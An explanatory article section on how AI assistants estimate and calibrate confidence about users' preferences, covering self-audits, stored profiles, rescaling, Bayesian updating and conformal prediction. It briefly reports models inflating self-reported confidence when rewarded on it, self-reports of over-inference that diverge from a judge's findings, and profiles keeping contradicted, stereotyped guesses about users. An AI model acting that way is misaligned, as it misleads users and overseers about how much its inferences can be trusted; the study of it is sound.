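| | Over-inference reported by the model | Over-inference found by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Strict model, answer 1 | 40% | 20% |
| Strict model, answer 2 | 70% | 50% |
| Lenient model, answer 1 | 5% | 40% |
| Lenient model, answer 2 | 15% | 60% |

Both models correctly identify their second answer as the worse one. But the lenient model reports an average of 10% when the judge finds 50%, while the strict model reports 55% when the judge finds 35%. Comparing their self-reported averages therefore shows only which model is more lenient. A developer can still use either self-audit to decide which answers to check first, provided they set a separate cutoff for each model. A rule such as "check everything above 30%" would flag every answer from the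 strict model and none from the lenient one.

The negative correlation is uncertain. It is based on twelve models from seven families, and its 95% bootstrap interval (−0.90 to +0.06) includes zero. Without Qwen3 8B and GPT-4o mini, it weakens to −0.33. Sun and colleagues suggest that stricter models also write more carefully, but Kimi K2.5 was the strictest model and still over-inferred more than average. It is safer to conclude that self-reports are no basis for choosing between models than that a low self-report is a bad sign.

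The result within models is also limited to ranking whole answers, whereas a stored profile needs a ranking of single entries. The benchmark couldn't test this because the models and the judge divided the answers into different claims. GPT-5.5 listed about 34 per answer and the judge about 12. Differences between the requests may also explain part of the success. Every model over-inferred most when describing homes, so a self-audit could rank answers better than chance just by rating home descriptions worse than gift ideas.

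### Stereotypes and piled-up guesses

MirageBench divides its personas into three groups of 50. Stereotypical personas, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, fit common expectations. Counter-stereotypical ones, such as a male kindergarten teacher who lifts weights, go against them, and neutral ones do neither. Over-inference was 44.8% for stereotypical personas, 43.9% for neutral ones and 37.0% for counter-stereotypical ones. All twelve models over-inferred more for stereotypical personas than for counter-stereotypical ones, by 4.0 to 10.5 points.

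About two-thirds of that gap came from claims in the stereotype class. The models never saw the full profiles, so the difference must have come from something in the three statements. The kindergarten teacher mentions a student who learned to tie his shoes, a scarf he knitted and a 500-pound deadlift, a combination that fits no common stereotype. The models made fewer unsupported claims about unusual people, but this doesn't mean they understand these people better, because a stereotyped guess is also more likely to be false for someone who defies the stereotype.

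Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot on how guesses about a user build up in memory. Each of twelve models kept a structured profile and updated it after each of eight messages from a user. GPT-5.5's profile grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first message to 125 after the eighth. Nine of the models added attributes at a nearly constant rate. The five models whose profiles grew fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of their entries per round, while GPT-5.4 nano replaced about 82% of its entries each round and its profile hardly grew.

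The pilot had only two personas, and its prompt told the models to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so some growth in the profiles was to be expected. It is more worrying that no model ever dropped an inference because of a contradiction, even though the prompt allowed it. GPT-5.5 inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. That remark should have lowered the model's confidence in the inference, though it doesn't rule it out. A profile that stores only the words "urban professional lifestyle" can't record such a change in confidence.

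### Storing the evidence with the guess

The repair begins with a label that shows where an entry came from. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) separates memory, meaning pieces of what the user wrote, from inference, meaning conclusions the user never stated. Sun and colleagues propose three labels: stated, inferred with a link to the evidence, and generated without evidence. They recommend treating inferences without a link as hypotheses, though they haven't tested whether this improves later answers. With such labels, the Nirvana note might look like this:

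| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Claim | Likes Nirvana |
| Origin | Inferred |
| Evidence | Asked for "bands like Nirvana" on March 4 |
| Model's own score | 4 out of 5 |
| Share of similar entries that users confirmed | 60% |

The evidence field lets the assistant reconsider the guess. If the user later mentions that the music was for a friend's party, the assistant can see that it no longer has any reason for the guess. The date shows how old the evidence is, and a count of separate occasions would show whether the entry is based on one remark or several.

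Checking the evidence before storage can also remove many bad entries. Zhang and colleagues had a language model extract user attributes from real conversations and give each a confidence score. They discarded attributes scored below 0.4, but many poor ones remained. They then trained a small classifier on human judgments to flag unsupported attributes, which they sent back to the language model for revision. In a test on 250 attributes, the share that human judges accepted rose from 58% to more than 90%. The judges were not the users, so they could assess only whether the evidence supported an attribute, not whether it was true.

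Some systems already store confidence levels that vary between entries. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes one that observes a person's screen and writes entries, each with reasons and a confidence score. It gave 0.8 to the entry that a researcher was working on a certain section of a paper, and 0.5 to one about a remark by the researcher's advisor. These entries mostly concern activities rather than preferences. The confidence scores had a Brier score of 0.17 and tended to be too low. A Brier score this low doesn't by itself show that the system can separate right entries from wrong ones, because the flight assistant that always reported 80% scored 0.16.

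*Conf-Profile* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) infers six attributes of users of the Chinese video platform Douyin: age, gender, industry, occupation, education and life stage. These are facts about people, not preferences, but the same format would suit a preference profile. Each entry has a value, a confidence score from 1 to 5 and the evidence behind it, and the model can answer "unknown". The paper also shows how the confidence in such a profile can fail.

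To produce training examples, a large model, DeepSeek-R1, profiles each user ten times. The method adds up the scores for each answer and keeps the one with the highest total. If "student" gets a score of 4 in seven runs and "teacher" gets a 5 in the other three, "student" wins by 28 to 15. The method then sorts the winning totals into five groups of about equal size and gives the groups new scores from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues call this step calibration, but it uses no information about which answers are right, so the top fifth gets a 5 whether 95% or 60% of its answers are correct.

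A smaller model then learns from these examples and goes through a further round of training. On 1,000 users who had confirmed their details in a questionnaire, the final scores separated better guesses from worse ones. Of all the model's answers, 64.8% were right, compared with 77.1% of those with a score of 5. Keeping only the answers with a score of 5 reduced recall, a measure of how many attributes the system still finds, from 84.5% to 30.4%. An assistant that treated a score of 5 out of 5 as near certainty would be overconfident by about 20 percentage points.

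One variant of the training made the confidence scores almost useless. In the second round, the model gained points for an answer that matched the confidence-weighted majority of its own attempts and lost points for one that didn't. The number of points rose with confidence, from 0.2 to 1. An answer that matches 60% of the time therefore earns an average of 0.2 points at full confidence (0.6 − 0.4) but only 0.04 at the lowest. In the variant, the points depended on the confidence the model was currently reporting, so it learned to report high scores nearly everywhere. Accuracy was then 61.4% for all answers and 61.9% for those with the top score, which made the scores almost as uninformative as the constant tag in Rehberger's profile. Li and colleagues avoided this by fixing the scores before the second round began.

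Turning a confidence score into a probability requires data on how often entries with that score are true, just as it does for a word such as "probably". A developer can ask users about a random sample of entries with the same score and store the share that are true. Stated and inferred entries need separate figures, and so do different kinds of claims. *Conf-Profile* reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96 out of 100 for gender but only 58 for life stage, so a confidence score of 5 is unlikely to correspond to the same probability for both.

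Corrections that users make on their own can't replace such a sample. Like approval of a finished booking, they make the system look more accurate than it is, because people correct only the entries they read and recognize as wrong.

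## Training and correcting a model so that its confidence follows the evidence

A developer can use a few hundred guesses with known outcomes to detect overconfidence in a model and correct it. The simplest correction adjusts the confidence numbers the model produces without changing the model itself. A more ambitious one trains the model to match its confidence to the evidence it has about a particular user.

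### Rescaling finished scores

Most rescaling methods work on the logit of a confidence p, which is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns it back into a probability. Temperature scaling divides the logit by a number T, while Platt scaling multiplies it by a and adds b:

Temperature scaling: new confidence = σ(logit(p) / T)

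Platt scaling: new confidence = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) describes both methods as using the parameter values that give the lowest log loss on cases outside the model's training data. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so 9 to 1 (90%) becomes 3 to 1 (75%). A temperature below 1 makes the model more confident.

Isotonic regression groups guesses by confidence and merges neighboring groups until accuracy no longer falls as confidence rises. The reliability diagram that chooses its bins from the data forms them in the same way. Isotonic regression then replaces each guess's confidence with the accuracy of its group. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of such corrections, calls isotonic regression arguably the most widely adopted method of its kind.

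The following invented example has 400 guesses at four levels of confidence. A temperature of about 2 gives the lowest log loss on them.

| 100 guesses each | Right | Original confidence | Temperature scaling (T = 2) | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 82% | 95% | 81% | 82% |
| Group 2 | 70% | 90% | 75% | 72% |
| Group 3 | 74% | 80% | 67% | 72% |
| Group 4 | 54% | 60% | 55% | 54% |
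| ECE | | 0.113 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.216 | 0.202 | 0.200 |
| ROC area | | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.625 |

Temperature scaling lowers average confidence from 81% to 70%, which is also the overall accuracy. It leaves the ROC area unchanged because it doesn't change how the guesses rank by confidence. Isotonic regression changes the area slightly because it assigns the same confidence to groups 2 and 3, which were in the wrong order. Its ECE of zero makes it look better calibrated than it is, since the ECE was measured on the same guesses used to fit the correction. Reporting 70% for every guess would give a Brier score of 0.210, and even the corrected confidences score only slightly better.

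Platt scaling gives almost the same result as temperature scaling here. Its extra number, b, matters when a model leans towards one answer. The off-the-shelf 3B model in the Luxembourg study probably put too many liked comments below 50%, and changing the temperature cannot move a probability across 50%. A shift of b = 0.81 raises a 40% chance of a like to 60%, so the model predicts a like, although the ranking of the comments does not change.

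With more than two options, temperature scaling divides each option's score by T. The top option stays on top, as *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes, but the ranking of separate guesses by confidence can change. Suppose an assistant gives three flights probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% for one traveler, and 58%, 42% and 0% for another. A temperature of 2 lowers the top probability to 46% for the first traveler and 54% for the second, so the assistant is now more confident in its guess for the second.

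The choice between methods depends mostly on how much data there is. Platt scaling fits two parameters, while isotonic regression can follow almost any pattern, including ones that arise by chance. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) warns that isotonic regression may overfit when the calibration set is small. One traveler's twenty answers are too few for any of these methods, so in practice the correction is fitted to answers pooled from many users.

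A pooled correction adjusts every 80% confidence estimate in the same way, so it can't help when 80% is too low for business travelers and too high for families. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with reward models, which score chatbot answers by how much people would like them. The same score can mean different things for a coding question and a creative writing task. Scores also drift while developers use them to train a chatbot, so an old correction becomes inaccurate.

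A confidence estimate needs new information to better distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, found that language models answering factual questions were often confident in a wrong answer because it was well known. When the researchers added measures of popularity to the confidence estimate, expected calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050 and average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.77 to 0.25. Rescaling alone might have achieved part of this improvement. A travel assistant could likewise consider a flight's overall popularity, but to learn what one traveler prefers, it needs that traveler's own choices.

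### Updating on one user's choices

Bayesian updating is the standard way to turn a person's choices into confidence about what they want. The ideal assistant in the flight task considers hundreds of possible users, but two are enough to show how the updating works.

Suppose a traveler cares mainly about price or mainly about duration. Past customers suggest a 70% chance of price and a 30% chance of duration. These starting figures are the prior. On the first trip, the traveler pays $400 for a five-hour flight instead of $150 for a ten-hour one. People who care about price would do this 20% of the time, and people who care about duration 80% of the time. The assistant multiplies each prior by the chance of the observed choice and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

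P(duration | first choice) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

On the second trip, the traveler takes the faster flight again, but this time it costs only slightly more. This choice is weaker evidence, because many people who care about price would also have made it.

| | Cares about price | Cares about duration |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of the first choice | 20% | 80% |
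| After the first choice | 37% | 63% |
| Chance of the second choice | 40% | 90% |
| After the second choice | 21% | 79% |

The assistant is now 79% confident that the traveler cares about duration, but it should be less confident about the next booking. If the third trip offers the same two flights as the first, the chance that the traveler takes the faster one is 0.79 × 0.8 + 0.21 × 0.2, or about 68%. More evidence for duration can raise this to at most 80%, because even travelers who care about duration take the slower flight one time in five.

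The calculation assumes that the two choices are separate pieces of evidence. If the traveler booked both flights in one sitting because of a tight schedule that week, the second choice adds little evidence to the first. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which concerns forecasts of events, describes a remedy, which is to raise each chance to a power below 1 before multiplying. With a power of 0.5, the two choices would bring the probability of duration to 56% instead of 79%.

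Two descriptions are rarely enough to cover what a user might want. *HyperTrace* (2026) keeps five descriptions of what a user might want from a chatbot, such as "concise implementation details", each with a weight. After the user picks an answer, a language model scores the options under each description, and a fixed rule raises the weights of the descriptions that predicted the choice. The method skips greetings and typos because they provide no evidence about preferences. The accuracy of the weights depends on the language model's scores, so the weights need the same checks as any other confidence estimate.

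### Training on guesses instead of answers

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models update in this way without help. Their 624 simulated users cover every combination of weights in the flight task except complete indifference. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user chose. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the results.

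The table shows how often each assistant picked the user's flight in those tests. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, untrained | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants (48 of the users) | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37% | 37% |
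| Gemma 2 9B, trained on true answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the ideal assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on true answers | 48% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the ideal assistant's guesses | 57% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on true answers | 43% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on the ideal assistant's guesses | 55% | 68% |

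The small untrained models learned almost nothing from four more choices. Giving Gemma thirty rounds or asking it to reason step by step didn't help either. Even with a description of the ideal assistant's beliefs about the user, Gemma picked the right flight only 38% of the time, so it had trouble applying preferences as well as inferring them. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better. In *BayesBench* (2026), which tested seven open models on tasks unrelated to preferences, larger models sometimes made the opposite error, overreacting to a series of coin tosses and moving to extreme probabilities.

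To train the models, Qiu and colleagues generated ten conversations per user. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user would choose. In the other, it recommended the ideal assistant's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. Training on the second version produced better models in all three families, by 13 to 15 points after round 5.

A model learns more from an ideal assistant's guesses, even the wrong ones, than from the right answers. In an early round, the right answer depends on preferences that the user has not yet revealed, so nothing in the conversation explains it. The ideal assistant bases its guess on the conversation, so the model can learn the rule that connects them. With far more data, training on right answers might work as well, because the effect of the unrevealed preferences would average out.

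The training also carried over to other tasks. Gemma's accuracy on simulated web shopping with real products rose from 54% to 73%, though training directly on shopping data brought it to 84%.

Qiu and colleagues had 500 real people state their preferences and then choose flights. Every assistant did much worse than with simulated users because many choices didn't fit the stated preferences. The ideal assistant was affected most, since it assumes that users never make mistakes and rules out any set of weights that conflicts with a choice. The trained language models did better than the ideal assistant, while the untrained models started well but didn't improve. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) write in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. Although this is a good first guess about most people, it is a poor reason to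 be confident about any particular person.

The researchers also asked the models direct questions about the user, such as how much price mattered on a scale of 1 to 5, and calculated a recommendation from the answers. This recommendation matched the model's own 81% of the time for the trained Gemma but only 35% for the trained Qwen. Qwen had learned to recommend flights but not to report what it believed about the user, so an auditor who relied on its reports would not be checking the beliefs behind its recommendations.

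### More decisive is not the same as overconfident

Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration. The October 2026 follow-up by Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the probabilities that the trained Gemma models gave to the three flights. The version trained on guesses picked the same flight as the ideal assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true answers. Its uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the ideal assistant's, at 0.61 compared with 0.30 for the other version.

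But both models were more decisive than the ideal assistant. On average, the model trained on guesses gave its chosen flight a probability of 74%, and the model trained on true answers gave its choice 72%, while the ideal assistant gave its choice 46%. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the models may be less sensitive to fine differences in uncertainty.

That is not evidence of overconfidence, because the ideal assistant's 46% is itself far too low. Its recommendation matches the user's choice 81% of the time. The low figure comes from the formula that turns the expected value U of each flight into a probability:

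P(flight j) = exp(β × U_j) / Σ exp(β × U_i)

The number β works like an inverse temperature. At β = 1, the setting behind the 46%, the probabilities are nearly flat. The language models' probabilities fit best at β = 4. At either setting, the assistant would still have to add up the probabilities of all the possible users who would take the flight to get the chance that the user takes it.

A fairer comparison is between each model's confidence and its own accuracy. If the accuracies from the first study carry over, the model trained on guesses would be close to calibrated on average, with 74% confidence and 76% accuracy, while the one trained on true answers would be overconfident by about 11 points, with 72% confidence and 61% accuracy. This is only a rough check, because the confidence and accuracy figures come from different test cases and neither study reports ECE.

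Training a model on the ideal assistant's guesses could still make it overconfident if it learned to imitate them too closely. The model learns which flight the assistant would pick, not how likely the user is to take it. A perfect imitator would be nearly 100% sure of each pick but right 81% of the time. Qiu and colleagues suggest training on explicit probability distributions as a next step. This would avoid the problem if those probabilities were calibrated, but rescaling the finished model's confidence would take less compute.

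The follow-up also tested whether the models' recommendations depend on what they have inferred about the user. The researchers replaced part of a model's internal activity with a pattern typical of users who strongly prefer, for example, low prices, and checked whether its recommendations changed as the ideal assistant's would. The model trained on guesses responded correctly 77% of the time, giving equal weight to cases that called for a change and cases that didn't. The model trained on true answers was correct 52% of the time, close to chance, so its confidence probably depends less on what it has inferred about the user than the other model's does.

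### A reward model that allows for doubt about the user

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, built doubt into a model of people's preferences between chatbot answers. An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score for everybody, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that someone prefers answer A:

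P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

If half the users like formal answers and half like casual ones, a model that gives each answer a single score for all users will score the two about equally, which reflects neither group's preference. Variational Reward Factorization instead scores each answer on several styles, such as concise or formal, and weights the styles differently for each user. The model learns the styles from all users' comparisons, so it can use what it learned from others when a new user has made only a few comparisons.

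The method begins by turning each of the user's past comparisons into a bell curve, with a location μ for the preference it suggests and a width s for how doubtful it is. It then combines the curves into one for the user, giving narrower curves more weight:

μ_user = Σ (μ_i / s_i²) / Σ (1 / s_i²)

s_user² = 1 / Σ (1 / s_i²)

For example, a comparison at location 0 with a width of 1 and another at location 1 with a width of 0.5 give a combined location of 0.8 and a width of 0.45. The width shrinks with every comparison, so a long record produces more certainty than a short one. A weakness of the formula is that the combined width doesn't depend on whether the comparisons agree, so two that point in opposite directions narrow the curve as much as two that match.

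Each shared style also has a location and a width. The method measures how far the user's curve is from each style and gives closer styles more weight. The weights add up to 100%.

Finally, the method discounts its prediction when the styles disagree. Suppose a user's weights are 75% for a concise style and 25% for a detailed one. Answer A beats answer B by 3 points in the concise style and loses by 1 point in the detailed style. The weighted average is a lead of 2 points, which an ordinary reward model would turn into a probability of 88%. The variance of the lead is 0.75 × (3 − 2)² + 0.25 × (−1 − 2)² = 3, and the method shrinks the lead accordingly:

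P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ(average lead / √(1 + π × variance / 8)) = σ(2 / 1.48) = 79%

If both styles had favored A by 2 points, the probability would have stayed at 88%. The training loss uses the discounted probability, so comparisons on which a user's styles conflict have less influence on what the model learns. But the discount depends on disagreement between styles, not directly on the length of the record, so a user with three comparisons that all fall near one style may get almost no discount.

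Lee and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary reward model. Besides PRISM, they used TL;DR, which contains people's choices between summaries, and PersonalLLM, which has simulated users.

| Dataset | ECE, ordinary model | ECE, new method | Brier, ordinary model | Brier, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.073 | 0.046 |
| PRISM | 0.084 | 0.027 | 0.240 | 0.224 |
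| TL;DR, 100 training comparisons per user | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.260 | 0.239 |
| TL;DR, 150 training comparisons per user | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.250 | 0.245 |

The improvement on PRISM is the most direct evidence so far that a model can learn better calibrated confidence about real people's preferences. Accuracy rose only from 60.1% to 61.8%, so the improvement was mostly in the level of confidence. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, so individual choices remained hard to predict.

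The study didn't rescale the ordinary model's confidence before the comparison, though doing so would have made the test fairer. An ECE of 0.084 implies that miscalibration adds at least 0.007 (its square) to the Brier score. Rescaling with a good temperature could therefore have closed roughly 0.007 or more of the new method's 0.017 lead without any personalization. The study reports only accuracy for the experiments that removed parts of the method, so they don't show which part improved calibration.

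Lee and colleagues argue that, on TL;DR, the method helps more when data are scarce. The results in the two settings fit this, but the new method's ECE also rose from 0.076 to 0.122 when each user supplied more training data, which doesn't follow from their argument. Results also varied considerably between training runs. The ordinary model's ECE in the larger setting had a standard deviation of 0.036, so the new method's slightly higher ECE there (0.122 versus 0.116) may be due to chance.

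### Too little confidence in a user's main tastes

Corrections for overconfidence usually pull probabilities closer together, but some systems already spread them too evenly. In *SPECTRA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2027) fine-tuned a language model to predict how a user's future activity would divide among categories, such as film genres. The activity was rating films and reviewing businesses, which is only indirect evidence of preferences. For each category, the method asks the model a yes-or-no question and takes the difference between its raw scores for "yes" and "no". It then converts the differences into shares that add up to 100%.

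This was more accurate than asking the same model for a list of five categories, which gives no probability to anything left out. But the predicted shares were too even across categories. On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the model predicted that drama would make up 8.7% of users' future activity and film noir 3.6%, but the actual shares were 16.6% and 0.2%. On Yelp, it predicted 8.7% for food and restaurants, which accounted for 63.9% of activity. An assistant that relied on these numbers would treat a user who reviews mostly restaurants as someone with scattered interests.

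The overall ECE on MovieLens was 0.0043, but for the six most common genres it was 0.0407, more than nine times as high. Errors can cancel out within a bin, as when a drama prediction is too low and a film noir prediction is too high. Audits of such predictions should therefore report the error for each category.

Lowering the temperature below 1 may be part of the remedy. The study left it at 1. Based only on the average shares, and treating all other categories as equal, a temperature of about 0.23 would raise the predicted share of restaurants on Yelp to its true level, while drama on MovieLens would need about 0.42. A developer would have to fit these values to users' later activity, and a single temperature for a whole catalog would also sharpen the predictions for people whose tastes are varied.

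## Building sets of likely preferences with conformal prediction

Rescaling and retraining improve a system's confidence estimate for a single guess. When that confidence is low, a prediction set, such as "four or five stars", may be more useful. Conformal prediction builds such a set by using the model's past errors to decide how many answers to include. Simply adding answers until the model's own probabilities total 90% would make the set too small if the model is overconfident.

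*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits Vovk and collaborators with developing the theory over several decades. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the technique makes no assumptions about the model and only minimal assumptions about the data. Data about individual users often violate even these minimal assumptions.

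### From past errors to a set

The simplest version is split conformal prediction. It needs a trained model and a calibration sample, meaning cases with known answers that played no part in the training. Suppose a film service has a model that gives a probability to each rating from one to five stars. The service takes one known rating from each of 19 users outside the training data and goes through four steps:

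1. Score each of the 19 ratings as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. If a user gave a film four stars and the model had put the chance of four stars at 30%, the score is 0.70. High scores mean bad predictions.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here n is the number of scores, α is the error rate the service accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 scores and a 90% target, this is the 18th smallest score (20 × 0.9). Suppose it is 0.85.
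4. For a new user and film, keep every rating that would score 0.85 or less. These are the ratings with a probability of at least 0.15.

The same threshold produces sets of different sizes:

| Rating | Probability for film 1 | Probability for film 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 4 stars | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 stars | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 2 stars | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 1 star | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Prediction set | 4 or 5 stars | 2, 3, 4 or 5 stars |

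A more overconfident model would more often give very low probabilities to the real ratings, which would raise the threshold. If the threshold rose to 0.97, the service would keep every rating with a probability of at least 0.03, and the set for film 1 would grow from two ratings to four. The model's probabilities would still be wrong, but the sets would be large enough to include the real rating as often as intended.

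Another possible score is the sum of the probabilities of all the ratings that the model gave a higher probability than the real one. The guarantee holds for any score that the developer fixes before looking at the calibration sample, even a useless one, but *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) notes that the guarantee doesn't by itself produce small sets. Small sets require a model that can tell likely answers from unlikely ones.

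### What the 90% refers to

If Y is the new user's real rating and C is the prediction set, the guarantee is:

P(Y is in C) ≥ 1 − α

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from one population meet this condition.

The proof depends only on how the new user's unknown score ranks alongside the 19 calibration scores. If the 20 cases are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The set contains the real rating exactly when the new score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score, which happens when it is among the 18 smallest of all 20. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%. Ties can only raise this figure. Without ties, coverage with n calibration scores exceeds the target by at most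 1/(n + 1), so the sets aren't needlessly cautious on average.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration samples, but the service has only one sample. With 19 scores, a threshold's true coverage typically differs from 90% by six or seven percentage points, and it is below 80% for about one sample in twelve. With 1,000 scores, the typical difference is about one point.

The 90% is also an average over easy and hard cases, which matters more for an assistant that has to act. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two language models on multiple-choice questions, a task unrelated to preferences. Coverage was within 0.6 points of the target in all 24 settings. At 90% coverage, the sets from one model, Qwen, contained an average of 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic. Its single-option sets were correct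 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic. Sets that list every option always include the correct one, so small sets can miss it more than 10% of the time while the average stays at 90%.

The same arithmetic applies to the Luxembourg news readers, whose reactions the fine-tuned 8B model predicted with 75.8% accuracy and almost perfect calibration. Reaching 90% coverage would require some of its sets to contain both "like" and "dislike". Adding the second answer corrects a set at most half the time, because a calibrated model's first choice is right at least half the time. Coverage would have to rise by 14.2 percentage points, so at least 28% of the sets would need both answers, and the sets with a single answer would be right at most 86% of the time. An assistant that treated those single-answer sets as 90% reliable would be overconfident.

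### How users break exchangeability

The film service took one rating from each user, but real logs contain many similar answers from each person. In an extreme case, the model predicts all of a given user's answers equally well, so that user's scores are identical. A sample of 500 answers from five users, 100 each, contains only five different scores. The rule picks the 451st smallest, which is the score of the hardest user to predict. A sixth user has a one in six chance of being harder to predict than all five, so coverage is 83% instead of 90%. Very active users make this worse because they dominate the sample, while a new customer is more likely to be an occasional user.

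Tastes also change. A threshold set on winter bookings may be too low in summer, when the same travelers fly with their children. Recalibrating on recent answers helps, but it leaves fewer scores for setting the threshold.

The system causes a third problem by choosing what users see. People mostly rate films that they picked or that the service recommended, so those ratings are not exchangeable with ratings of films chosen at random from the catalog. A problem also arises if an assistant builds sets for 100 restaurants and recommends the one with the most promising set. The guarantee covers the average restaurant, but this one may rank first because of an error in its favor.

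When a system makes decisions in stages, each decision affects which cases reach the next stage, and this can break conformal prediction's coverage guarantee. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, restore the guarantee by calibrating each stage on a fresh sample of cases that passed the earlier stages. In a simulation of inventory management, coverage at the final stage was 81.98% against a target of 81.82%. A travel assistant that asks a second question only when its first set of likely preferences is too wide would similarly have to calibrate the second set on travelers whose first set was also too wide.

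### A new user or a new item

The simplest way to handle repeated answers is to draw one at random from each user. This discards data, but the 783 test readers in Luxembourg would still supply 783 scores. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) introduced hierarchical conformal prediction, which keeps all the answers and gives each user the same total weight. With 19 users, each gets 5%, and the remaining 5% goes to the new user, whose unknown scores the method treats as infinitely high. Each user's weight is split equally among their answers, so an answer gets 0.05% if the user gave 100 and 1% if the user gave five. The threshold is the lowest score with at least 90% of the weight at or below it.

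This covers the first answer of a new user, but an assistant more often has to predict a new answer from a user it already knows a little about. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) points out that hierarchical conformal prediction then has to discard the user's earlier answers. The known user's record stops at an arbitrary point while the other users' records are complete, so the known user is not exchangeable with them.

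Their solution is to assign the known user another user's record length. Suppose a traveler has answered six questions. The method randomly picks a reference user with more than six answers and removes that person from the calibration sample. If that person had 20 answers, the method treats the traveler as someone with 20 answers, of which it has seen six. It uses the first three answers from the traveler and from each remaining calibration user to adjust that person's predictions. The traveler's next three answers count towards the threshold with their real scores, and the 14 missing answers count as having infinitely high scores.

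The resulting sets contain the traveler's next answer at least 90% of the time and reflect some of what the traveler has said. This holds only if the number of answers people give is unrelated to their tastes, which is doubtful for most services because heavy users often differ from occasional ones. Mallick and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on American incomes, not on preferences.

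The three approaches make different promises:

| Source of the threshold | What has to be exchangeable | What the 90% describes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from many other users | The new user and the earlier users | An average over users |
| The user's own earlier answers | The user's next answer and the earlier ones | This user, averaged over their answers |
| Both | Users, and the answers of each user | An average over users, with sets adapted to this one |

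Only the second approach gives any guarantee for a particular person. With the other two, coverage could be 99% for most users and 50% for a few. Setting separate thresholds for groups of users can reduce such differences, but no method can guarantee 90% coverage in every individual situation without stronger assumptions about the data.

### Nine answers for one person

A threshold based on one person's own answers needs a minimum number of them. The most cautious finite threshold is the highest score seen so far. The next answer will score higher than all n earlier ones with a probability of 1/(n + 1), so this threshold covers n/(n + 1) of cases. Reaching 90% takes at least nine scored answers:

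n / (n + 1) ≥ 0.9, so n ≥ 9

With eight answers, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores. No such score exists, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains every option. A 95% target requires at least 19 answers, and an 80% target requires at least four. These are in addition to any answers the developer used to fit the model to this user.

Few datasets contain that many answers per person. PRISM, the collection of ratings of chatbot answers that several studies above used, asked each participant for six conversations. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports 8,011 conversations from 1,500 people, or between five and six each. If each conversation supplies one scored choice, the highest possible target for someone with six is 86%. Participants also gave about 46 individual ratings each, but ratings from one conversation are not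 exchangeable with a rating from the person's next conversation, because they concern the same topic and, after the opening turn, answers from a single model.

A follow-up, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), brought back 530 of the participants two years later and recorded 8,473 conversations, about 16 each. In each of four rounds, the participant wrote one opening prompt, chose the best of four answers and then talked to all four models in parallel. This adds four opening choices to the six earlier ones. Ten scores are slightly more than enough for a finite threshold at 90%, but only if the person's tastes and the quality of the predictions stayed the same for two years.

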